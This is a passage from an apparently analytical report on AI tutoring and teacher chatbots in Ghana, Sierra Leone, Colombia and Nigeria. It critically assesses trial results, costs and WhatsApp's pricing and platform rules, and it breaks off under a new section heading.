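Arapai needs a school computer that can run a language model. Rori, a mathematics tutor from the school network Rising Academies, runs on distant servers and teaches through WhatsApp, so a pupil needs only a phone with WhatsApp and a mobile signal. Rori grew out of the lessons the network broadcast by radio when Ebola and then Covid-19 closed schools. Rising Academies has more than 250,000 pupils in 700 schools across Sierra Leone, Liberia, Ghana and Rwanda, according to its chief technology officer, Aggarwal, in *Rori*. Rori has been free to the public since November 2022, but the evidence that pupils learn from it comes from supervised sessions in Ghanaian schools.

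### From the first test to the next level

Henkel, Horne-Robinson and colleagues (2024), in *Effective and Scalable Math Support*, describe a course that begins with a diagnostic test in the chat to estimate the pupil's level. Rori then picks a starting point among more than 500 short lessons for Grades 1 to 9. Each lesson gives a brief explanation followed by practice questions, which pupils work out on paper and answer by typing. After a wrong answer Rori sends a hint, and if the pupil is still stuck, a worked solution.

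To decide which lesson comes next, Rori keeps a running estimate of the chance that the pupil has learned the skill, using Bayesian knowledge tracing, a method that allows for lucky guesses and careless slips. Suppose the estimate is 40%, pupils who know the skill slip 10% of the time, and pupils who don't know it guess correctly 20% of the time. A correct answer raises the estimate to 0.4 × 0.9 ÷ (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.2), or 75%, and a second one raises it to 93%. A wrong first answer would lower it to 8%. The method also adds a little after each question, because the pupil may have learned from it. When a lesson looks too hard, Rori moves the pupil to a more suitable one.

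The Rori team prepares the lessons, questions, hints and solutions in advance, so this part of the tutor is adaptive software inside a chat window. The language model has a smaller role, holding short conversations on set topics. *Safe Generative Chats in a WhatsApp Intelligent Tutoring System* (Levonian and Henkel, 2024) describes one such conversation, about the idea that ability grows with practice. In it, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 follows a fixed sequence of steps, ends each message with a question and stops after ten turns. A filter checks every message, and if a pupil seems to be at risk of harm, the system ends the chat and alerts staff.

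In a public release from February to May 2024, the researchers judged none of the model's messages objectionable across 8,755 chats. However, pupils finished only 39% of the chats, compared with about 60% in a supervised classroom test. Later that year, every new user got a chat about the history of African mathematics. For *Detecting Student Intent for Chat-Based Intelligent Tutoring Systems*, Cutler, Levonian and Christie (2025) sampled 806 of the users' messages and found that about 9% were attempts to leave or change the subject, such as "Pls can we go straight to the teaching". The best program they tried for detecting these attempts caught only half of them.

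Rori began showing these chats to new users in 2024, after the trial in Ghana had ended. The trial's results therefore provide evidence mainly about structured practice with hints, and little about what a language model adds.

Rori works only in English, so pupils must be able to read and type it. Text messages use little data. If a half-hour session has 30 messages each way and each takes 2 kilobytes, it uses about 120 kilobytes, and 60 sessions use about 7 megabytes, roughly as much as two minutes of low-quality video. WhatsApp also uses less data than a downloaded app or a web page, according to *Are LLMs Useful in the Poorest Schools?* (2023).

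### Why the phones stay at school

Anyone with WhatsApp can use Rori at home, but the people who do may be quite different from the pupils in the trial, who were about 12 on average. Among the users in Cutler and colleagues' sample who gave an age, the median was 19, and only 30% were under 18. Younger children usually depend on a parent's phone, if the family has one.

School phones remove that barrier. In a later pilot, the team planned to put Rori on phones that stayed at school, according to *AI, implementation and academic outcomes in poor resource settings* (2024), a trial plan in the AEA RCT Registry, which is a public register of trials. Teachers would supervise the sessions, and staff would collect the phones and lock them in cages built for each school, which would also keep them away from pupils in the comparison classes. The researchers planned to record how much each phone was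 used and how many phones were left at the end.

Phones need much less electricity than Malawi's tablets. A phone with a chat open on its screen draws perhaps 1 to 1.5 watts, so six half-hour sessions would use about a quarter of a typical battery. A school with electricity on only two or three evenings a week could probably keep a set of phones charged. The phones connect directly to the mobile network, so a power cut at the school doesn't end the lesson unless the mast also fails.

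WhatsApp ties an account to a phone number, so when pupils share a phone, one child's mistakes will change the level of the next child's lesson unless Rori identifies which pupil is using it.

### The 2023 trial

Henkel and colleagues ran the trial in 11 Rising Academies schools in Ghana with similar locations, curricula and teaching methods. They randomly assigned five schools to use Rori, and the other six carried on as before. Pupils in the Rori schools had two 30-minute sessions a week for eight months, during time meant for extracurricular activities, with teachers there to help. Both groups took the same 35-question test in February and August 2023.

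One version of the paper describes about 1,000 pupils and another about 500, but the result in each comes from the same group of about 477 who took both tests. The larger number covers everyone in the study. Of these, 850 took the first test, but the 213 Grade 9 pupils among them missed the second because they were preparing for national exams, and another 160 pupils missed it, mostly because of irregular attendance.

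| Grades 3 to 8 | Rori schools (5) | Comparison schools (6) |
|---|---|---|
| Pupils who took the first test | 336 | 301 |
| Pupils who took both | 236 | 241 |
| Share who missed the second | 30% | 20% |
| Average score in February, out of 35 | 20.3 | 20.2 |
| Average score in August | 25.4 | 22.3 |
| Gain | 5.1 | 2.1 |

The Rori pupils gained 3 points more, or 0.36 standard deviations, where one standard deviation is about 8.2 points (the abstract of the longer version gives 0.37). That is more than three times the median effect in education trials in poorer countries.

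Chukura (2026), in *AI Doesn't Need Perfect Classrooms*, equates the gain with roughly an extra year of schooling. This is fair for these schools, where the comparison pupils gained only 2.1 points between the tests. The gain is a little under half a year against the benchmark of 0.8 SD for a good school year.

### Few schools and an extra hour a week

Henkel and colleagues put the odds of a chance result below one in a thousand, but their calculation treats every pupil as independent. Pupils in the same school share teachers and conditions, so 43 pupils from one school provide less information than 43 from different schools. The team reported in its plan for the pilot that differences between schools accounted for about 9% of the variation in the 2023 starting scores. If the same holds for gains, the margin of error is about 2.2 times as large as in the paper, since √(1 + 42 × 0.09) ≈ 2.2.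 The plausible range is then roughly zero to 0.7 SD. The gain is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

The missing pupils also make the result less certain, because those who missed the second test had scored about two points lower on the first, and more of them were in the Rori schools. If the 100 missing Rori pupils learned no more than comparison pupils did, the average gain for everyone who started in the Rori schools would be about 0.26 SD.

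Rori pupils also had an extra hour of mathematics a week, up to about 30 hours between the tests, while the comparison pupils did something else during that time. As in Malawi's eight-month tablet trial, the gain therefore combines the effects of the software and the extra study time.

The test covered skills from Grades 3 to 5, although the pupils were in Grades 3 to 8, so it measured basic arithmetic and simple algebra more than the mathematics older pupils were studying. Some older pupils already had full marks in February and their scores couldn't rise, which may have hidden part of the gain. Henkel and colleagues write that the benefit extended from Grade 3 to Grade 9, but no Grade 9 pupil took the second test. They checked that the two groups were similar in age and gender but did not report separate gains for girls and boys, or for weak and strong pupils.

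Rising Academies staff entered the scores, and two of the four researchers worked for the network. Rori's *Learning Outcomes* page uses the figure of 1,000 pupils and attributes the gain to those who used Rori regularly, though the researchers had no detailed attendance records. *The Path to Conversational AI Tutors* (2026), a review that found very few extensive evaluations of such tutors, classes the trial as a preliminary study.

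The schools were also unusually well prepared. They were used to regular testing and observation, and staff visited often during the trial to check that sessions went ahead. The comparison schools belonged to the same network, so this doesn't explain the gap between the groups, but an ordinary government school may not be able to run the sessions as reliably.

### Government schools and a larger trial

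In The Learning Agency's *5 Questions with the Developers of the Math Chatbot Rori*, a developer hoped Rori could have a real impact in West African government schools if the team first solved some technical and practical problems. The University of Ghana and Rising Academies designed the pilot to test whether other schools could run Rori with less oversight.

J-PAL's *AI, implementation and academic outcomes in low-resource settings* gives the original plan as 24 schools. The team recruited 17: eight Rising Academies schools, four other low-cost private schools and five government schools. It expected about 2,531 pupils in Grades 6 to 9, with 1,260 using Rori and 1,271 in comparison classes. These figures date from before the pilot began, so the number who took part may differ.

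Rori classes were to use the tutor for at least an hour a week from February to May 2025, after mathematics teachers had three days of training. Outside the Rising Academies schools, the team chose the Rori classes by lot, so a school might use Rori in Grade 6 and have its Grade 7 as a comparison. The Rising Academies schools kept the groups from the earlier trial, so some pupils there may already have used Rori for two years. All the schools were in the same neighbourhood, which makes them easier to compare but means the pilot can't show how Rori would work in a village with a weak signal.

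The pilot was too small to settle whether Rori works outside the network. The researchers calculated that they could reliably detect only a gain of at least 0.488 SD, more than the gain in 2023. If Rori had worked as well as it did in 2023, the pilot would have had only about an even chance of showing it. Comparing types of school would be harder still, because some groups had only four or five schools.

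The team has not published results from the pilot, which the AEA RCT Registry still lists as in development. There are no public figures on lost phones, charging, network failures or how many sessions teachers ran. The only account of what happened is a short one in J-PAL's *Scaling AI-Powered Math Tutoring Across Diverse Educational Contexts*, the summary of the larger trial that followed. It reports that the pilot showed the programme was feasible, but "feasible" could mean that teachers ran nearly all the planned sessions or only half of them. It also mentions lessons about contamination, which occurs when pupils in comparison classes get some of the programme.

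The full-scale trial won funding in a September 2025 round. The researchers plan to recruit 45 schools and about 8,100 pupils, randomly assign classes, and give the Rori classes an hour a week with the tutor. Calculated as in the pilot, the smallest detectable gain would fall to about 0.3 SD (0.488 × √(17 ÷ 45)), or less if the researchers adjust for starting scores. The trial should be able to confirm a gain like the one in 2023, but it could still miss a smaller, more typical one.

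### What five dollars leaves out

Chukura puts Rori's marginal cost at about 5 dollars a child, the figure in the shorter version of the trial paper. This is the cost of adding one more pupil to a programme that is already running. It leaves out the cost of writing 500 lessons, building the software and making the visits that kept the trial schools on schedule. The longer version of the paper gives a cost as low as 10 dollars per pupil a year, including phones, data and the use of Rori's software.

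A ministry would also have to budget for teachers' time and, since 1 October 2026, for WhatsApp's charges for replies. According to Meta's *Pricing on the WhatsApp Business Platform* (2026), messages from pupils are free, and each business phone number, such as Rori's, can send 1,000 free replies a month, after which the business pays for each one. If Rori sent each pupil 30 replies, a class of 40 would use up the month's allowance in one half-hour session.

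Meta's price for Ghana is its regional "Rest of Africa" rate. The table uses Brazil's price of 0.68 cents a reply as a stand-in for that rate, and its other assumptions are also illustrative.

| Yearly cost per pupil | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Phone | 60 dollars, shared by four pupils in turn, kept three years | $5.00 |
| Teacher's time | 30 hours at 2 dollars an hour, class of 40 | $1.50 |
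| WhatsApp replies | 30 in each of 60 sessions, at 0.68 cents | $12.24 |
| Total | | $18.74 |

The reply charge is the largest cost and the least certain. Rori could halve it by combining its comment on one answer with the next question in a single message. Still, the charge alone could be more than twice the 5-dollar estimate, which dates from when Meta charged by the conversation and a long session cost no more than a short one. Replies were free from November 2024 until the end of September 2026.

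A gain of 0.36 SD at 5 dollars a pupil works out at nine learning-adjusted years of schooling per 100 dollars, two and a half times the figure for phone tutoring with human tutors. At 18.74 dollars a pupil, the same gain works out at about 2.4 years, and an ordinary gain of 0.10 SD at about 0.7.

Prepared lessons also save money on AI. Meta estimates that a fairly simple model from another company costs about 2 cents per reply. At that price, generating all 1,800 replies would add 36 dollars per pupil a year. Meta sells a competing AI service, so it has a reason to quote a high figure, and a short question to a cheap model can cost much less.

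Missing a payment can also stop the lessons. Meta (2026) warned businesses that once charges began, it would stop delivering their replies unless they had a payment method on file. Meta can change prices every quarter with a month's notice, while a school usually sets its budget for a year.

### WhatsApp's rules on AI chatbots

Since 15 January 2026, Meta has barred companies from using WhatsApp's business service to offer AI chatbots as their main product. It argued the service was built for companies to talk to their customers, according to Digital Watch's *Meta changes WhatsApp terms to block third-party AI assistants*. The terms quoted by 9to5Mac cover language models, general-purpose assistants and "similar technologies". They allow AI in a supporting role, and Meta decides what counts as one "in its sole discretion".

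The WhatsApp ban probably doesn't cover Rori in its current form. Meta's *New pricing policy for AI Providers leveraging the WhatsApp Business Platform* (2026) describes the banned products as general-purpose assistants, and Meta's price list allows for ordinary businesses answering customers with AI from other companies. Rori teaches only mathematics, mostly with prepared lessons. A tutor that let pupils ask a language model about any subject would be much closer to what Meta bans, even if it were free and only schools used it. Adding more open conversation to Rori could therefore put its place on WhatsApp at risk and raise its costs.

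Meta allows general-purpose assistants on WhatsApp only where the law requires it to. In October 2026 that meant the European Economic Area, Brazil and Türkiye, and no African country. *EU orders Meta to stop blocking rival AI chatbots on WhatsApp* (Moon, 2026) reported in June that the European Commission had ordered Meta to reopen WhatsApp to rival chatbots. A Ghanaian school would have no such order to rely on if Meta blocked its tutor.

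Rori's lessons are already written, so the team could move them to a website or an app. In schools that supply the phones and data, the main drawbacks would be the software work and a greater need for a steady connection. The move could be harder on pupils at home, because mobile operators in many countries sell cheap data bundles that work only with WhatsApp. A family that relies on one would have to buy ordinary data to keep using the tutor.

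## Sierra Leone: a chatbot on teachers' phones

Each pupil needs a phone while practising with Rori. In Sierra Leone, only teachers use theTeacher.AI, another WhatsApp chatbot. They ask it for explanations, lesson plans or practice questions on their own phones. Fab AI, which builds AI tools for education, created the chatbot and worked with EducAid, the charity that also ran some of Sierra Leone's onecourse tablets.

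### Few schools with power, most with a signal

In 2020, 34% of Sierra Leone's secondary schools had electricity and 8% had internet, compared with 6% and 1% of primary schools. Mobile coverage reached 86% of schools, but the signal is often slow. As of 2022, the basic 2G network covered 93% of the population, 3G covered 83% and 4G only 50%, according to *Are LLMs Useful in the Poorest Schools?*, an early account of theTeacher.AI. About one person in ten therefore lived where 2G was the only signal.

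These figures favour a device that teachers can charge elsewhere and connect through the phone network. At Malawi's ratio of five pupils to a tablet, a primary school with 300 pupils would need 60 tablets, and almost certainly solar panels and batteries as well. The same school might have seven teachers, and those with smartphones already find somewhere to charge them. A teacher can ask the chatbot a question in the evening and use the answer in a lesson for fifty children the next morning. EdTech Hub's *Country Brief Sierra Leone* (2020) describes One Tablet Per School, a programme the education ministry tested in 80 schools. A single tablet may be useful to the staff, but it can't give a class much practice.

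The developers chose WhatsApp because it works with a weak signal and most teachers already know it. EdTech Hub reports that the ministry's staff also chose WhatsApp for a chatbot that looks up figures such as the number of teachers. Cannanure, Yinkfu and colleagues tested a WhatsApp chatbot for training teachers in Cameroon, reasoning that web-based courses can exclude those who rely on a phone (*Teacher Professional Development on WhatsApp and LLMs*, 2026).

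Giving AI to teachers still leaves some schools out. About one school in seven had no mobile coverage in 2020, and some teachers have only a basic phone. FHI 360's *New AI chatbot aims to boost teacher pedagogical support* describes the same difficulty with another chatbot for teachers. The non-profit hopes to move it to WhatsApp, but not everyone where it is used has a smartphone.

### What teachers asked, and how many kept asking

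A teacher types a question into WhatsApp, and a server passes it to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, a language model the developers set up for Sierra Leonean schools. The answer comes back as text. The first pilot was free to teachers but had no dedicated funding, so teachers got little structured support.

Teachers mostly wanted the chatbot to explain ideas, plan lessons and help with writing. Mason-Sesay, who runs EducAid in Sierra Leone, writes in *High-tech Solutions in Low-tech Contexts* that they asked for vocabulary lists, short explanatory texts and practice questions in subjects including mathematics, science and business economics.

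The largest study of how teachers used the chatbot is *Could AI Leapfrog the Web?* by Björkegren, Choi and colleagues (2025), who analysed 40,350 queries sent over 17 months. They report 529 teachers in the newest version, from December 2025, and 469 in an earlier version, for the same number of queries. With 529 teachers, the average is 76 queries each, or about one a week.

Use fell steeply over the period covered by that average. About 70% of the teachers used the chatbot in the first month, but the share later settled at around 25%, so a minority of regular users must have sent most of the later queries. Some of the others may have got what they needed, since a teacher with a good set of fraction exercises can reuse them next year. Others probably lost interest, ran out of data or found the answers unhelpful, but the totals don't distinguish between these reasons.

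Teachers with degrees used the chatbot more than those without, but the difference was not statistically significant. If the difference is real, the chatbot would mainly benefit pupils who already have the best-qualified teachers. A larger study to test this would be worth doing, because the usual argument for such tools is that they help the least-trained teachers most.

In every month of the study, more teachers used AI than web search for help with teaching. This is weaker evidence that they preferred AI than it seems, because the project had given them the chatbot and introduced them to it, while nobody had trained them to search the web.

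EducAid tested how much support teachers needed by comparing four groups of 40. One group got early access and an introduction, another got access and a short training session, and a third got full training in how to write requests, followed by coaching. The comparison group got access only in the last month, with no support. The coached teachers used the chatbot most and for the widest range of tasks. Mason-Sesay gives no figures for the groups and does not say whether EducAid assigned teachers to them at random, so the coached group may have had keener teachers from the start. Still, the finding fits the 25% figure, which comes from a pilot with little support.

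### What a web page costs and what an AI reply costs

Björkegren and colleagues searched for the teachers' queries on google.com.sl, the Sierra Leonean version of Google, and compared the data needed to load the top results with the data in the chatbot's replies. The average page was more than 3,000 times as large as a chatbot reply. The earlier version of the paper calculated the cost of the difference using a mobile data price of 1.01 dollars per gigabyte.

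| | Web pages | AI replies |
|---|---|---|
| Average size | 2,499 kilobytes | 0.80 kilobytes |
| Data for a thousand | 2.38 gigabytes | 0.0008 gigabytes |
| Cost of that data | $2.41 | Less than $0.001 |
| Cost of computing | Not counted | About $0.30 |
| Total for a thousand | $2.41 | $0.30 |

Nearly all the cost of an AI reply comes from running the language model, and almost none from data. On these figures, AI is 87% cheaper than the web. The newest version of the paper raises the saving to 98%, most likely because models have become cheaper. If the cost of the web pages has not changed, a thousand AI replies would now cost about 5 cents.

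The comparison is between plain-text AI replies and whole web pages, and most of a 2,499-kilobyte page is images, code and adverts. The words in an 800-word article take up about 5 kilobytes, six times as much as the average AI reply, so the size of a web page depends on how its publisher designs it. If AI replies cost 30 cents per thousand, a reply and a web page cost the same when the page is about 310 kilobytes. At 5 cents per thousand, they cost the same when the page is about 50 kilobytes. A ministry could make its lesson notes cheaper to read than an AI reply by publishing them as plain text pages, but it would first have to write them, and they would not answer a particular teacher's question.

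The 0.80-kilobyte figure also excludes some of what WhatsApp sends, such as the teacher's question, encryption and delivery receipts. Even if each exchange used 10 kilobytes, a web page would still need 250 times as much data.

Who pays matters more than app overhead. Teachers pay for the data, which costs them 2.41 dollars for a thousand web pages and almost nothing for a thousand chatbot replies. The organisation that runs the chatbot pays for the computing, and the service ends if the organisation's grant ends.

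A service like theTeacher.AI also has to pay Meta for WhatsApp replies. If it were as busy as theTeacher.AI was, with about 2,400 replies a month, it would pay for roughly 1,400 of them after the free allowance. At the rate of 0.68 cents assumed for Rori, that is more than 9 dollars a month, or almost 4 dollars per thousand replies, counting the free ones. A reply would then cost more in total than a web page, although the teacher would still pay almost nothing. theTeacher.AI also lets a language model answer open questions, so it is closer than Rori to the general-purpose assistants that Meta bars from WhatsApp.

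If a teacher had opened one web page for each of the 76 queries, the data would have cost about 18 cents over the 17 months, so the chatbot's saving is unlikely to change how anyone prepares lessons. Speed probably matters more. At 100 kilobits a second, a plausible speed on 2G, a 2,499-kilobyte page takes over three minutes to load, and a teacher who has to open three pages to find an answer would wait ten minutes. The text of a chatbot's reply loads in a fraction of a second, plus the time the model needs to write it.

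### Blind ratings of the answers

Björkegren and colleagues asked a separate group of teachers to rate AI replies and web results for the same queries without knowing which was which. On average, the teachers rated the AI replies as more relevant, helpful and correct.

The result for relevance is plausible because only 2% of the web pages came from Sierra Leone, and most were designed for readers in other countries. Also, if a teacher asks for ten practice questions on percentages, a chatbot writes them, while a search engine returns pages that may contain some.

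The result for correctness deserves more caution. The raters were teachers, who can judge well whether a text would work in class, but many Sierra Leonean teachers have few qualifications and may miss errors. GPT-3.5 is now an old model, though, and current ones make far fewer mistakes on school subjects. The study did not test whether teachers taught better lessons after reading the answers.

### Lessons copied onto cardboard

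EducAid's teachers copy AI-written exercises by hand onto flattened cardboard boxes because their classes have no printer and little paper. They now use several AI tools besides theTeacher.AI, including ChatGPT, Copilot, Perplexity and Suno, which they use to make learning songs.

Mason-Sesay describes a 60-minute lesson that starts with a short introduction. The pupils then move around a carousel of five activities on cardboard, where they speak, listen, read and write using the new vocabulary. If they spend ten minutes on each, ten minutes remain for the introduction and a quick question to each pupil at the end. The pupils need no electricity, device or connection, and the teacher can reuse the cardboard with another class.

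Pupils lose the tutoring itself, because cardboard activities can't mark an answer or choose an easier question. A teacher can make activities at several levels, but has to work out which one each pupil in a large class needs. An error copied from the AI also reaches more pupils than an error in a chat with one pupil, because the whole class and every class after it use the same activity. Mason-Sesay stresses that people have to keep checking the AI's work for accuracy.

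EducAid has not measured any effect on learning. Mason-Sesay reports from early observations that the lessons are more interactive and lead to "genuine learning", but observers who know a lesson's purpose can easily mistake a lively class for one that is learning more. In 2026 the charity expected to work with more than 1,200 primary and secondary schools and to assess pupils' learning and teachers' workload. In 2022, 95.8% of Sierra Leone's ten-year-olds could not read and understand a text for their age.

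*Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports the only measured gain from a chatbot in Sierra Leonean classrooms, 0.26 standard deviations (SD). In that trial, pupils used the AI themselves on equipment supplied for the trial.

### A trial of AI lesson planning in Bogotá

The best test so far of whether AI for teachers helps pupils comes from Colombia. *Complementing Teachers* (Barrera-Osorio and Muñoz-Morales, 2026) reports early results for Shaia, a lesson-planning tool from the Colombian company Mentu Labs. Teachers use it to prepare mathematics lessons with different activities for pupils at different levels. It is meant to save preparation time and widen the range of methods teachers use. Pupils still have ordinary lessons during school hours.

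The researchers sorted 158 public schools in low-income parts of Bogotá into 52 groups of similar schools, then randomly assigned schools within each group, 70 in total, to Shaia. All mathematics teachers in Grades 6 to 9 at those 70 schools were offered the tool and training, but they could decline. Some schools also declined, and in a few groups a comparison school replaced one that had dropped out. These replacements compromised the random assignment, because a school that accepts a vacant place may be more motivated than one that does not. The researchers therefore plan to leave out the groups with replacements. They also have a stricter sample of 90 schools, 40 with Shaia and 50 without, that kept their original assignment.

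The early results come from only 29 schools, 15 with Shaia and 14 without. Pupils took a mathematics test in August 2025 and another in November. *Can Artificial Intelligence Help Teachers Close Learning Gaps in Bogota?*, from the research organisation Innovations for Poverty Action (IPA), gives the average scores.

| Share of answers correct | Shaia schools | Comparison schools |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 31.8% | 32.1% |
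| About three months later | 34.8% | 31.6% |
| Boys' lead over girls at the later test | 1.26 points | 2.09 points |

Barrera-Osorio and Muñoz-Morales estimate a gain of about 0.2 SD when they compare all the Shaia schools with all the others, and about 0.4 SD when they compare schools only within the original groups. They prefer the lower figure because few of those groups had both Shaia and other schools among the 29. Even 0.2 SD is twice the usual gain. The gain came mostly from questions on probability and statistics and from problem-solving.

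These figures could easily change. The researchers did not pick the 29 schools at random, and they drew them from all 158, including groups where the lottery had broken down. They argue that the 29 resemble the rest on many measures, which is reassuring, but the schools could still differ in ways they did not measure, such as how keen the head teacher is. The narrower gap between girls and boys is less than one percentage point, which is too small to show much with so few schools.

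It is also unclear how Shaia would have raised scores. Teachers in both groups reported similar classroom organisation, lesson structure and planning time, although those with Shaia had a more favourable view of AI. Better activities within the same lesson structure could explain the gain, since a survey might miss them. But if teachers taught as before, a gain of 0.2 SD in three months would be surprising, and some of it may come from differences between the schools. IPA found higher scores where teachers used the tool and the training more, but those teachers may be better at their jobs anyway. The final tests, due before December 2026, should help settle the question.

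Even a clear success in Bogotá would be only partial evidence for Sierra Leone. The Colombian teachers had an average of 20 years' experience, and most had postgraduate training. Over 84% of their pupils already used AI on their own. A weaker teacher has more to gain from a good lesson plan but may find it harder to judge the plan, adapt it or answer the questions it raises in class.

### How small a gain would pay

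AI for teachers has to help only a little to be worth its cost. The International Rescue Committee, an aid organisation, runs aprendIA, a WhatsApp assistant that gives Nigerian teachers short courses and advice on subjects such as classroom management, in English and Hausa. About 5,800 teachers use it, and the organisation aims to reach 137,000 teachers and facilitators by 2028. It expects the programme to cost about 13 dollars per teacher a year at that scale, far more than the few cents of computing needed to answer a teacher's questions. For a class of 40, that is about 33 cents per pupil, compared with just under 7 dollars for Malawi's tablets.

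Phone tutoring produces about 3.6 learning-adjusted years of schooling per 100 dollars. A teachers' chatbot costing 33 cents per pupil would be as cost-effective if pupils gained an average of 0.01 SD. If only a quarter of the teachers kept using it, as in Sierra Leone, those teachers' pupils would have to gain about 0.04 SD, which is less than half the effect of an ordinary education programme.

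A gain that small would be almost impossible to confirm. Even the researchers testing Malawi's tablets don't expect to detect a gain below 0.12 SD. A trial of normal size can't distinguish a worthwhile gain of 0.01 SD from zero, so a ministry could spend years on a teachers' chatbot that does nothing and find no clear evidence against it. Low cost is a good reason to try such a tool, but it does not show that pupils learn more.

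The comparison with tablets also depends on how much of their benefit comes from individual practice. VSO's projector classes suggest that a well-prepared lesson for the whole class can provide much of the same benefit. But the weakest readers did better with their own tablets, so they are the most likely to miss out when a teacher with fifty children and a better lesson plan replaces a device that responds to each child's answers.

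The teacher also decides whether the AI reaches the class. If a teacher stops using the chatbot, the whole class loses any benefit from it, whereas five pupils in Malawi whose tablet breaks can often share another. EducAid's pilot suggests that regular coaching helps keep teachers using the chatbot, but coaching costs much more than the chatbot's replies. The International Rescue Committee plans to start measuring aprendIA's impact in 2027.

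## Nigeria: after-school lessons with Copilot in schools that had computer labs

In June and July 2024, the World Bank ran a six-week pilot in Benin City, the capital of Nigeria's Edo state, to see whether a free chatbot could tutor pupils in English. Pupils used the chatbot themselves in computer labs after school, whereas in Sierra Leone teachers consult one and bring its answers to class. The pilot is the source of the widely repeated claim that AI gave Nigerian pupils nearly two years of learning in six weeks.

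### An afternoon in the lab

*From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) describes a course of twelve 90-minute sessions, two a week, for pupils in the first year of senior secondary school, who are usually about 15. On average, 30 pupils came to each session and sat in pairs at the computers. They used Microsoft Copilot, which was then free and ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.

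Each session covered a topic from that week's ordinary English lessons, such as synonyms or argumentative essays. Pupils began by sending Copilot a long message, written by the team, in which they introduced themselves as pupils in Benin City and asked it to act as an English tutor. Copilot was to explain the topic, ask a question and wait. It was to give a hint after one wrong answer and the solution only after a second. The team saved these messages on the computers so that slow typists could copy them, though De Simone later doubted that this had worked well.

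After that, each pair directed its own conversation. The teacher walked around, checked that pupils were on topic and suggested further questions to those who were stuck. These conversations were much more open-ended than those pupils have with Rori, the mathematics tutor on WhatsApp in Ghana, so this trial is better evidence of what a language model can add.

About 45 teachers, including some who taught chemistry or mathematics, attended a three-day training course. They spent the first day on their fear that AI would replace them and the last day on what might go wrong, such as lost connections in the rainy season.

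### Schools with a room for computers

The team chose nine public schools because they had computer labs, but De Simone, Barron and Tiberti (2025) said in a talk about the trial that none of the labs had internet before the pilot and many had no computers. The World Bank donated more than 200 of its own used computers, and the team supplied internet through routers and mobile signal.

The schools were therefore poorer than the phrase "computer lab" suggests, but they still had an advantage over most. The speakers said that even a spare room for a lab was uncommon and that the nine schools were probably not representative. All nine were in one city, where mobile signal is usually better than in a village. Because so few schools were suitable, the researchers assigned pupils by lottery instead of whole schools, so programme and comparison pupils sat in the same classrooms every day.

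Pupils also had to volunteer, and 52% of those eligible did. The volunteers had scored slightly higher than the others in the first-term exam and slightly lower in the second, so they were not clearly stronger pupils. The researchers have no information about the homes of those who did not volunteer. Pupils who had to work after school or travel a long way home may have been less likely to sign up.

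Power cuts and dropped connections were common. *From chalkboards to chatbots in Nigeria*, by the World Bank team that ran the pilot, says that the rainy season often made them worse and that backup power and connections were crucial. Monitors recorded power, internet, attendance and punctuality at each session, but the researchers have published no figures on outages. They report only that pupils could use the chatbot in "the majority of the sessions", which could mean 55% or 95%. The data they released in December 2025 include attendance records and the monitors' blank form, but the file list shows no log of power or internet.

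Attendance is the best available measure of how well the programme ran. Programme pupils attended 72% of sessions on average, or about 13 of the planned 18 hours. Flooding, teacher strikes and after-school jobs kept some pupils away, according to the World Bank's *From chalkboards to chatbots*. The team offered snacks and meals to encourage pupils to stay.

### What pupils gained

Both groups took a multiple-choice test on paper, without the chatbot, at the end of the programme. Most questions were on English, and the rest were on AI and basic digital concepts. The researchers also collected marks from the schools' own English exam at the end of the third term.

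The table gives the intent-to-treat effects in standard deviations (SD). The last column adjusts for pupils who missed the tests by giving extra weight to tested pupils who resemble them in gender, school and earlier exam score.

| Test | Gain | Plausible range | Gain adjusted for missing pupils |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole test | 0.31 | 0.18 to 0.44 | 0.27 |
| English questions | 0.24 | 0.10 to 0.37 | 0.19 |
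| Knowledge of AI | 0.31 | 0.16 to 0.46 | 0.30 |
| Digital skills | 0.14 | −0.01 to 0.29 | 0.10 |
| School's own English exam | 0.21 | 0.07 to 0.34 | 0.13 |

The headline figure of 0.31 SD combines English with knowledge of AI. Programme pupils had spent six weeks using a chatbot and had heard from teachers about its mistakes, while comparison pupils had no such lessons, so a gain on the AI questions is unsurprising. The English gain of 0.24 SD is a better measure of the tutoring's effect. The median effect on reading in trials in poorer countries is 0.14 SD, and about 70% of the effects on language are smaller than the English gain in Edo. The gain in digital skills is small enough that it could be due to chance.

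The school exam is the most demanding test of the programme because the researchers had no part in setting it and it covered the whole year's work. The gain of 0.21 SD on this exam suggests that pupils learned more than the answers to the researchers' own questions. But this result also shrinks the most, by about a third, after the adjustment for missing pupils. Schools held the exam on 12 July, the day after the last session, so it can't show whether the gain lasted.

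De Simone and colleagues equate the gain in English with a year and a half of ordinary schooling, because pupils in Nigeria normally learn so little in a year. Against the benchmark of 0.8 SD for a good school year, the gain equals less than four months of schooling. A ministry needs the second figure to compare Edo with programmes in other countries.

### Missing pupils

The lottery gave places to 657 pupils and assigned 671 to the comparison group. Only 422 programme pupils and 337 comparison pupils took the final test, so 36% and 50% were missing, respectively. The main estimates also exclude pupils without a second-term exam score, which leaves 654, fewer than half of those in the lottery.

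This weakens the trial's main strength, which is that a lottery makes the two groups alike on average. They may stop being alike if different kinds of pupils drop out of each. For example, the programme would look worse than it was if keen comparison pupils took the test while others skipped it, and better if programme pupils who had struggled with the computers stayed away.

De Simone and colleagues used a method called Lee bounds to check how much uneven test-taking could have changed their results. When a larger share of one group takes the test, the method drops the surplus from that group. Dropping its best scorers gives the lowest plausible effect, and dropping its worst scorers gives the highest. They report effects of 0.26 to 0.33 SD for the whole test and 0.20 to 0.24 SD for English.

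These ranges look too narrow for so much drop-out. Among the 654 pupils in the main estimates, equalising the two groups requires dropping about 12% of the programme pupils. If scores follow a bell curve, removing the top 12% lowers the average by about 0.2 SD. The lower limit for the effect on the whole test would then be nearer 0.1 SD than 0.26. If everyone who took the test is counted, the method would drop about 22%, and the lower limit would be around zero. The researchers applied the method school by school, which usually narrows the range, but probably not by this much.

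The worst case is unlikely because it assumes that all the surplus programme pupils were among the top scorers. The tested pupils in the two groups were similar in age, gender, home background and earlier marks, so the adjusted figures in the table are a more reasonable guess. The adjusted gain in English is about 0.2 SD, which is still larger than usual.

In December 2025 the World Bank's own analysts reran the calculations and got the same results (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025, *Reproducibility package for From Chalkboards To Chatbots*). This shows that the team's data and code produce the published figures. The check would not necessarily catch a mistake in the code, and it did not repeat the trial with new pupils.

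### One large school

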